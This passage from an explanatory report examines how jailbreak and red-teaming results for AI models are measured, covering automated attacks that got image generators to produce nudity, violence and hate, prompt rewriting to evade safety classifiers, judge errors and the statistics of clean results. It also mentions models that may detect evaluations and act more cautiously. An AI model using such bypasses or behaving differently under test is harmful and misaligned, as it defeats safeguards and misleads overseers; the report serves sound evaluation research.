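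For sexual prompts, by contrast, only 10.4% led to a safe image, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. Protection against sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on blocking, so an attack that gets past the filters has little else to overcome.

The new model showed an unsafe image for 0.52% of sexual prompts, compared with 2.07% for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0. These percentages fit a test of 193 prompts, with one unsafe image from the new model and four from the old. OpenAI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting them.

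In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) describe an automated attacker they built at the company White Circle. It invents general strategies, uses each to write many prompts, and keeps the strategies whose images score best. They tested it on recent image models from OpenAI and Google, and on OpenAI's much older DALL·E 3, and it got all of them to produce nudes. They have withheld the strategies and prompts.

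The attacker first made 2,500 image requests to find good strategies, then another 1,500 using the best five. Each prompt got three tries and counted as a success if at least one image was explicit. In the second phase, people confirmed successes for 13.3% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. At three requests per prompt, the GPT-Image-2 figure is about 16 of roughly 500 prompts. That result is for the default moderation setting, and OpenAI also offers a much more permissive one.

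The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had counted 24.4%, 15.8% and 5.1% of prompts as successes, but human reviewers rejected between a third and nearly half of those. In a separate check, Gemini also missed about 30% of the DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 images that people had labelled explicit, so the confirmed rates are probably somewhat low if people reviewed only the images it had flagged. The labellers belonged to the research team, and their agreement on nudity was only moderate.

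Kharlapenko and colleagues also argue that weak judges inflated many earlier results. When they reran one earlier method on DALL·E 3, a standard nudity detector counted successes for 17 of 33 prompts (52%), but their own judge accepted only 3 of the 990 images. They report this as 0.3%, which is a rate per image. Those 3 images came from at most 3 prompts, so the comparable rate per prompt is at most 9%. The team compared its own method with best-effort reconstructions of rival methods, and some of the originals may have performed better.

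The newest models were weaker in at least one other category than they were on nudity. Most of the other rates in the table below are estimates. The team multiplied the success rate the judge reported by the share of its verdicts that people had confirmed in a sample.

| Type of image | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
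| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Comparing the models row by row is risky because the team used a different prompt-writing model for violence and self-injury on DALL·E 3. GPT-Image-2's results still differ strikingly between categories. It held up best on nudity, so a headline about nudes leaves out the categories where it did worse.

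White Circle's rates are close to OpenAI's for nudity, but about ten times higher for violence and more than eighty times higher for hate. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for 2.07% of sexual prompts, 1.93% of violent ones and 0.36% of hateful ones. ChatGPT Images 2.0 appears to use GPT-Image-2, the model that White Circle tested.

Some of the gap must come from the attack, since White Circle's program could learn from its failures and had three tries per prompt. Some probably comes from differing definitions, especially for hate, the category on which White Circle's labellers agreed least. OpenAI's figures are a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could get from the model, though neither set of figures is its true failure rate.

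A refusal count can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. In one of Ma and colleagues' attacks on image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro refused 2 of 100 prompts for nudity, produced harmless images for 73 and harmful images for 25. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 refused 58 and produced 12 harmful images. When the team used the same method to seek hateful images, Seedream did worse, producing 84 harmful images to Nano Banana Pro's 33. A model judge made these decisions without human confirmation, so White Circle's doubts about automated judges apply here too.

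Some attacks on image generators need no automated search. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a company that red-teams AI systems, showed that a simple prompt could make Grok produce such images without explicitly asking for them. The same jailbreak had already worked on ChatGPT. Months earlier, Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) had described another way past ChatGPT's safeguards, which could produce sexualised images of real people. These demonstrations show that the flaws existed and took little effort to exploit, but they can't be compared with White Circle's rates because they don't include a count of failed attempts.

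### Audio, video and the first weeks after a release

Some products transcribe speech before passing it to the model, so a text classifier can check the transcript, though it may contain mistakes. Others feed the audio directly to the model, which leaves a text classifier nothing to check unless the developer adds a transcript. With video, a filter that samples a few frames can miss what happens between them, or a meaning that depends on their order.

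There is much less evidence on audio and video than on still images. Ford, Ma and Gray Swan all tested only text and still images. The voice-app comparison by Lee and colleagues gives some reason for concern, but it didn't involve jailbreaks.

*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026) shows that a weakness found with still images can extend to generated video, but it doesn't establish how often. It tested AI models used as filters, including GPT-4o and Gemini, and found that they missed between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual images, depending on the filter. The researchers then trained a language model to rewrite prompts so that the resulting images would evade detection, and found that the failures carried over to the video generators Sora and Veo 3.

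The same study found that rewritten prompts raised the chance of a sexual image from DALL·E 3 from zero to over 50%. White Circle's reviewers confirmed a rate of 13.3% for nudity, but the two teams used different prompts and different criteria for success. The higher figure is a weak basis for estimating the risk from video until someone rescores both sets of images in the same way.

The earliest tests will probably neglect images, audio and video because of time pressure, as the Italian institute's did. New adversarial images take much longer to make than typed attacks, which can be generated and revised quickly and automatically. Ma and colleagues included images but relied on existing collections, the oldest from 2023.

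A tester with little time could still learn something useful by sending each of a few hundred new requests twice, once as text and once with its key content in a picture or recording. The tester would also need to check that the model understood the picture or recording, because otherwise a failure to understand would look like a working safeguard.

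## When does an attack count as a success?

Kharlapenko's team reported successes per prompt, Croft reported them per conversational turn, and the Italian institute reported them per pair of intent and attack. Any of these figures can be called an "attack success rate", whether it comes from one attempt or hundreds, and however the judge defines harm. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model and publish very different numbers.

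### The formula and its variants

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of the success rate. A tester takes n harmful intents and tries each one up to K times. J(i, t) is 1 if the judge counts the answer to intent i on attempt t as a success for the attacker, and 0 if not.

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ max[J(i, 1), J(i, 2), …, J(i, K)]

The maximum is 1 if any attempt on an intent succeeded, so this rate is the share of intents with at least one successful attempt.

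Other testers divide the number of successes by the number of attempts. Suppose a tester tries 100 intents 50 times each, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per intent could be anywhere from 2%, if all the successes fell on the same two intents, to 100%, if each fell on a different one, so a reader can't work it out from the number of successes alone.

The formula also counts an intent as unlocked after a single success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead requires all K attempts to succeed. An attack that works 90% of the time would score 99.999% if at least one of five attempts had to succeed, but 59% if all five did. The first rule fits an attacker who needs only one answer, while the second measures how dependable the attack is.

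Similarly, testers who try several versions of an attack can report only the best version's success rate or count every intent for which any version worked. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that the best version failed on some intents for which others worked. A developer who defended only against the best version would still be vulnerable on those intents.

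### How retries raise the rate

If each of 50 attempts independently has a 2% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore about 64%.

Real attempts are not this simple, partly because intents differ in difficulty. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success on half the intents and no chance on the rest, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts per intent succeed on only about 44% of intents. If every attempt succeeds on 2% of intents and none succeeds on the rest, 50 attempts per intent succeed on just 2%. Attempts on the same intent also aren't independent. Similar wordings tend to fail together, while an adaptive attacker's later attempts may have a better chance than the first.

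In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the result of 1,000 attempts per intent from 100. The obvious method, applying the retry formula to each intent's observed rate, tends to predict too few successes because it gives an intent with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, this method predicted success on 77% of intents, but the actual figure was 93%.

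The team instead assumed that the intents' chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of intents that resist N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The tester estimates α from the first 100 attempts. A small α means that many intents have a chance close to zero, so retrying adds successes slowly. This method predicted 89% for the same attack. Its average error across all the tests was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

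Retries can also change which attack looks best. In the same study, an attack that randomly altered letters did worse than a specially trained attack model when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts, the random attack was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of intents, compared with 75% for the trained model.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a well-known result from an earlier paper, which reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The attack with the higher rate had 392 answers per harmful request to choose from, while the other had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98% of the time.

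Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. They used a setting that makes the model's answers more random and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, a single try at the same plain requests had succeeded 31% of the time, and the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Even so, much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from the retries.

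Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary setting. They sent 50 plain requests to a Llama 2 model once each, and none of their three judges counted any successes. When they sent each request 100 times, 100%, 80% or 50% of the requests succeeded at least once, depending on the judge.

### How judges go wrong

The 100% success rate came from a keyword check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Some answers that passed this check were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 50% rate came from a language model that uses a written rubric to score how specific and convincing an answer is. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated the rate at about 42%.

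The same three judges also disagreed about real attacks. The table gives success rates over 150 cases, made up of 50 requests to each of three small open models.

| Attack | Keyword check | Trained classifier | Model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the study's eight attacks according to the keyword check and the least successful according to the rubric. The team read 50 of the final answers to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was the strictest on every attack. The rubric accepted more than a third of the fictional-scenario answers, all of which the classifier rejected. Nobody had checked the rubric judge against human labels in this setting,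 so its figures aren't necessarily correct.

An answer can also be detailed, harmful in tone and wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers in which models gave deliberately false help instead of refusing. Five existing types of judge accepted 57% to 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, SEAV, checks each step of an answer by web search and checks that the steps come in a workable order. It still accepted 42%. They did not confirm that every answer was wrong, so some of these acceptances may have been correct.

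The judge that accepted 96% of the false answers had agreed with human labels on 92% of a separate collection of jailbreak answers, slightly more than SEAV did. A judge can therefore do well on typical answers and still fail badly on false ones.

Wu and colleagues also applied SEAV to multi-step answers that four public collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 51%, 35% and 22% of them in three collections and none in the fourth. SEAV may be wrong in some cases where it disagrees with the original labels. Correctness is also the wrong test for some requests. If a model gives a faulty recipe for a chemical weapon, the safeguard has failed even though the attacker has gained nothing usable.

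A correct answer may still be of little use to an attacker who could easily have found it elsewhere. SEAV's fact-checking doesn't screen out such answers and may even favour them, because it accepts a step when it finds web sources that support it.

Some of the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused are harmless, such as one for tips on adult dating apps. The researchers examined the ten requests filed under political activities and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Harmless requests like these probably inflate both the 83% success rate for plain requests and the 88% for the best jailbreak.

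Researchers often leave the definition of harm to the judge model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Twenty-three gave no definition of harm, and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever their judge model classified as harmful.

The team then ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers to one attack, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. One researcher labelled all the answers by hand and found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, which is not a meaningful difference. Two judges produced larger gaps, in opposite directions. A widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%.

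The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's answers to misinformation requests, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the gap found with OpenAI's tool was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and that gap was largely an error. The success rate also depends on the cut-off on a judge's scale. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted but 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

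Automated judges do worst on answers that look harmful at first. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Germany and Canada had people label 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful. The people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). On a balanced selection of these answers, four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Even when nearly all the judges agreed, they were sometimes wrong, because they had the same weaknesses.

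The title's "coin flip" fairly describes those contested answers, but not jailbreak tests as a whole. The researchers had excluded every answer the first judge rated safe, including most plain refusals. In Wan's broader sample, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers.

A judge's false alarms inflate the success rate much more when an attack is allowed many retries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, would count about 39.5% of intents as unlocked after 50 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. In a real example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack based on mass retries had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

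### When can two rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues answer this question with measurement theory, which deals with how well a number reflects what it is supposed to measure. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack would succeed under a particular threat model. The threat model defines what counts as success, the attackers' goals, and the access and resources available to them.

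They then set two conditions for a sound comparison. It must make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities, and each test must measure its own probability accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, and adding patients wouldn't help. The two tests can use different procedures. For example, a test in English and a test in French need different prompts but can still measure the same thing.

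Two hypothetical studies show how easily the first condition fails. Model A always gives useful help with 10 of 100 harmful intents and always refuses the other 90. On each attempt at any intent, Model B has a 2% chance of giving useful help, an 18% chance of giving a vague, useless answer, and an 80% chance of refusing. The first study makes one attempt per intent and counts only useful help as a success. The second study uses either a different judge or a different attempt budget.

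| Study | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First: one attempt, strict judge | 10% | 2% |
| Second, with a lenient judge that accepts any non-refusal | 10% | 20% |
| Second, with 50 attempts and the strict judge | 10% | 64% |

Model B looks safer in the first study and Model A looks safer in both versions of the second, although the models are the same and the arithmetic is correct throughout. The 50-attempt result is the relevant one if the concern is attackers who retry. Model B's 20% figure is a poor guide to how much help an attacker would get, but it would matter to a developer who wants the model to refuse outright.

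The second condition can fail even when two models face exactly the same test. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average, a test with one attempt per intent will then report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, the true attack success rate is 50% for each model and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures for the first model, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

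In one published case, the choice of judge changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. The attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36%, respectively, with a ChatGPT judge.

### Comparing models within one study

A tester can avoid many of these problems by using the same intents, attacks, budget and judge for every model and comparing models only within that study. The Italian institute did this for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It normally counts an attack as a success when four of its five judge models agree. Its updated report, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), also gives the success rates for every other threshold.

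| Model | 1 vote needed | 2 votes needed | 3 votes needed | 4 votes needed | All 5 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate no matter how many panel votes are required to count an attack as a success. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more are required.

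Using the same panel for every model doesn't guarantee that the panel's biases leave the gaps between models unchanged, though Franco argues that it does. The judges may assess one model's style of answer more accurately than another's. In a small manual check of Fable 5.1's unanimously confirmed answers, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and most of those went on to give the harmful content. The panel counted them as successes, which Franco thinks was right. A judge swayed by the openings would have missed them and made Fable 5.1 look safer. The institute has not yet had people check the panel's verdicts on a large scale.

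Only a large bias in the judging could erase Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under the four-vote rule. More than half of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 would have to be false while all of those against Fable 5 were real, or the scoring would have to detect successes against Fable 5 less than half as often as those against Opus 4.8. Either is possible. A much smaller bias could reverse the half-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 at the one-vote threshold.

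Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared attacks. Under all eight of their judges, an attack that alters the model's internal workings had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than one that adds text to the prompt. Large differences within one study can therefore be trustworthy even when the exact rates are not.

Comparisons between types of harm are weaker, even for one model in one study. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers rarely match the difficulty of their requests across categories. A model may do worse on hate speech than on adult content only because the hate speech requests were harder to recognise as harmful.

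### What a report must state

The three teams' recommendations overlap heavily. For a reader to be able to use an attack success rate, the report needs to state:

- what counts as a success, including whether compliance is enough or the answer must also be correct and useful
- the number of successes and what the tester divided it by
- how many attempts each intent received, when the attack stopped, and preferably the rate at several budgets
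- the success rate of the same requests sent plainly, with the same number of attempts
- which intents the tester used, how they were chosen and why answering them would be harmful
- the exact model, settings and attack versions
- the judge's version, instructions and cut-off, and its error rates against human labels for each model and attack

Most testers won't have time to label hundreds of answers per model in launch week, but they can save every answer and verdict so that others can later apply a different judge, cut-off or denominator. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Franco could calculate the rates for all five thresholds without running another attack because the institute had kept each judge's vote.

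## What can one success prove, and what can a clean result prove?

One success that other people can reproduce proves that the safeguards can fail in that way. A clean result, in which no attack succeeded, only puts an upper limit on how often they fail against the kinds of attack the testers tried. Even with perfect scoring, it can't prove that they never fail.

### What a single success leaves open

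Reproducing a success matters because a single one may be a judge's mistake or, as Anthropic said of some Fable 5 screenshots, another model's answer. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a procedure would wrongly report a success 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by 100. A test that finds no successes barely changes those odds, because a model that produces the output only very rarely would probably pass.

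Proving that a failure exists does little to establish how often it occurs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives an extreme example, a mathematical result that guardrails on a model's output make infinitely many errors. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all possible outputs. The paper acknowledges that the result sets no minimum on the guardrails' average error rate and does not determine how likely or costly a successful attack is.

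One successful jailbreak also doesn't show how many other requests the same technique would unblock, or how much the answers would help an attacker. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, but Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws.

### How a clean result limits the failure rate

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

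p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests, has 520 items. For n = 520, the formula gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 trials. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The rule of three, which divides 3 by n, gives nearly the same answer.

A 95% upper limit of 0.57% doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model's failure rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

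The same formula shows how many trials a tester needs for rarer failures. The figures below are Kaur's.

| True failure rate | Trials needed to make a clean result less than 5% likely | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials would, more often than not, show no failures on a test the size of AdvBench. The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is plenty to reliably detect a 1% failure rate but too few for 0.1%.

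All of this assumes that trials are independent, but testers often write many prompts from one template, and such prompts tend to fail together. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation statistically for published figures.

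The limit is also too low if the judge misses real successes, or if the testing software records an attack as failed when it could not score the attempt. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes the second problem as routine. The limit also doesn't cover attacks outside the test, so five hundred failed role-play prompts are almost no evidence of how the model handles a request hidden in a picture.

### How far should a result change anyone's mind?

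Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

In most of the paper's examples, an acceptable model fails half as often as a risky one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that developers most often claim. For a clean result on n independent trials, the ratio is

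Λ = [(1 − p_risky) / (1 − p_acceptable)]ⁿ

If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 trials gives a likelihood ratio of 0.073. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should give the risky one a probability of about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should lower that probability only to about 44%.

The second result arises because failures at a rate of 0.1% are too rare for 520 trials to provide much evidence about them. The choice of a 50% reduction does not explain it, since the ratio would be 0.59 even if the alternative were a model that never fails.

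Kaur uses this formula to derive a boundary, the failure rate below which a clean result can't shift the odds by a chosen factor. To halve the odds, the boundary is approximately 1.39 divided by the number of trials. It is about 0.27% for 520 trials and about one in 72,000 for 100,000 trials, which Kaur takes as a practical maximum. For failure rates well below the boundary, a clean result barely changes the odds.

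Dangerous capabilities call for more evidence than it takes to halve the odds. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. Those odds must fall to 0.01 before release makes sense, which takes 915 clean trials if the risky rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur concludes that when a harm may be rarer than the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is that rare, because nobody has measured those rates well. The rate also depends on the scoring rule. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as failures raises the rate, which may make a clean result informative again, though about a broader and milder kind of failure.

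A single failure can have a surprising effect in this framework. The table converts Kaur's figures into the factors by which a 520-trial test would multiply the odds.

| Risky rate v acceptable rate | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% v 0.5% | 13.7 times towards acceptable | 6.8 times towards acceptable |
| 0.5% v 0.25% | 3.7 times towards acceptable | 1.8 times towards acceptable |
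| 0.1% v 0.05% | 1.3 times towards acceptable | 1.5 times towards risky |
| 0.01% v 0.005% | 1.03 times towards acceptable | 1.9 times towards risky |

In the first row, a risky model would fail about five times in 520 trials and an acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure fits the acceptable model better.

This makes one of the paper's headline claims easy to misread. Kaur writes that above a certain failure rate, a clean result outweighs a single reproduced failure, and gives 1% as the example. But at 1%, both results support the same conclusion, so neither outweighs the other. With 520 trials, the risky rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to count against the model and still be weaker evidence than a clean result.

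The 1% case also doesn't make a reproduced jailbreak reassuring. Both hypotheses in the table assume that the model sometimes fails, so the test only helps to choose between two failure rates. If a developer had claimed that the model never gives a certain kind of help, one genuine failure would disprove the claim.

### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

The prompts in an adaptive attack are not independent trials. If the first few answers lead a tester towards an approach that can't work, the next hundred prompts may all fail for the same reason.

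Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial must start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would multiply the sample size by the number of prompts in the campaign, and Kaur expects this to be the most common way of misusing the framework in an evaluator's favour.

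The upper limit becomes very weak when n is the number of campaigns. After one clean campaign, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 95%. After five clean campaigns, it is still 45%. These limits seem absurdly high for what may be weeks of expert work because the formula doesn't account for the experts' skill.

The likelihood ratio depends on how often this kind of campaign succeeds against risky models and how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. Suppose those rates are 90% and 10%. A risky model then withstands a campaign 10% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time, so one clean campaign gives a ratio of 1/9. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves or doubles the odds. With fixed prompts and failure rates of 0.1% for risky models and 0.05% for acceptable ones, a tester would need about 4,400 clean trials to get the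 same amount of evidence.

Now suppose that a campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign gives a likelihood ratio of only 10/15, because either kind of model would probably have been broken. Five clean campaigns together give (10/15)⁵, or about 0.13. That is 2.92 bits of evidence, less than the other team got from a single run.

Both campaigns have a 90% success rate against risky models, so reporting only that rate would make them look equally informative. The figures are invented for illustration, and Kaur does not estimate them for any real team or attack.

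### Checking that the test could have found something

To estimate the 90% in this example, testers need to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the weakness, and record how often they succeed. If they fail there too, a clean result on the new model may only mean that the attacks were poor or the software was broken. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report success rates against them.

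FAR.AI's July comparison used the same attacks on all four models, which gave it something close to a positive control. The attacks produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the toolkit clearly worked. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's summary, still calls the clean results "not a certificate of safety". The two broken models were jailbroken with known techniques, which shows that the toolkit can detect that kind of weakness, but not that it would detect a subtler one in a better-defended model.

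A developer can provide a closer control by giving testers the same model with some of its safeguards removed. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied versions with full production safeguards, a version without the separate biological classifiers, and one with no biological safeguards, not even trained refusals. In one test, SecureBio asked for help with evading screening. The fully protected versions refused throughout, which on its own would have been a clean result. But an early version without the classifiers rarely refused, although the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra had refused.

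The comparison showed that the requests could get the model to comply and that nearly all the protection came from the classifiers, so an attacker who got past them would have met little further resistance. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

The success rate on a positive control overstates what the test can detect if the new model recognises the test and behaves more cautiously. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a related warning to the Astra system card about tests of the model's own conduct. OpenAI wrote that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, partly because the model may be aware of the evaluation.

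The other number, the success rate against acceptable models, is harder to obtain. Measuring it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Kaur suggests using a deliberately high estimate when the true rate is unknown. This understates the value of a clean result, but that is safer than overstating it.

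Kaur acknowledges the paper's other limits. The mathematics is elementary, and the central bound dates from 1983. Kaur assumed the harm rates because developers publish few usable figures, so the contrast between common and rare harms is more reliable than any exact percentage. The eight test collections measure different things, and one measures over-refusal. The boundary assumes that a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials to find. Adaptive attacks might find rare failures more efficiently, which would move the boundary, and Kaur calls this the most important open question about the results.

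### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

Developers often summarise months of red teaming in a sentence of this kind and include the number of hours. After the government's order in June, Anthropic cited thousands of hours of work by several groups on Fable 5. Hours measure effort, but they aren't an input to any of the formulas above, which require the number of independent campaigns and the rate at which the same teams succeed against a model known to have a universal jailbreak.

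Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours would give a 95% upper limit of about one per 1,000 hours only if testers found them at a constant average rate. The rate is unlikely to be constant, because testers learn as they go and several partial bypasses may suddenly combine into a complete one. A count of zero also leaves out the progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that the UK institute had reported before the launch.

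Computing time also doesn't show how many independent searches were run. OpenAI's estimate of 200,000 GPU-hours for part of its automated attacks on Astra shows only that the search was large.

The result also depends on who does the testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when their access or resources are limited, and that the choice of testers, their instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change the outcome. Astra's testing may be an example. OpenAI's own team, which had fuller access, found jailbreaks, while the four outside firms found none that met the company's criteria. But the firms may have tested a version in which OpenAI had already fixed the flaws, so the difference doesn't prove that they missed anything.

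Both developers claim that finding a universal jailbreak takes a lot of time and skill. Neither presents its clean result as proof that none exists. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one for its models, and OpenAI thinks it likely that some exist for any model based on deep learning. Long, unsuccessful searches by capable people support the claim of difficulty, especially if the same people have recently broken other models.

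A more informative statement than "thousands of hours", though a much less impressive one, would be that six teams worked separately for 200 hours each, and that all six broke a control model within that time but none broke the new one. The upper limit on the chance that another such team would succeed is then about 39%, even before taking the control into account.

### From a test result to harm among users

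A success rate under attack is not the share of users who receive harmful answers. To get from one to the other, we need at least the share of conversations that are attacks:

harmful answers = conversations × share that are attacks × success rate per attack

Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time and the model has ten million conversations. It will give about 200 harmful answers if one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, but only about two if one in 100,000 is. A jailbreak test can estimate the 2% success rate, but not the share of conversations that are attacks, because every conversation in the test is an attack.

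Even the 2% figure may not hold outside testing. Real attackers have different goals from testers, and many will copy a technique that already works instead of trying thousands that don't. Ordinary users may also receive harmful answers without attempting a jailbreak, and the formula doesn't count those.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of one set of high-risk biology attacks, compared with 97.3% for Astra. Other AI models had written the attacks specifically to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI ran them without the production safeguards. Sol's low score therefore does not mean that it gave harmful answers to 94% of biology questions, and OpenAI says that performance on these prompts does not represent real traffic.

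Kaur tried to measure how much tests differ from ordinary use by comparing two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is expected, since most people aren't attacking the chatbot. To study misuse, the test prompts should be compared with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

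The unit of measurement can also make a result hard to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not say how many were harmful. The card therefore gives a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which a user's risk depends on.

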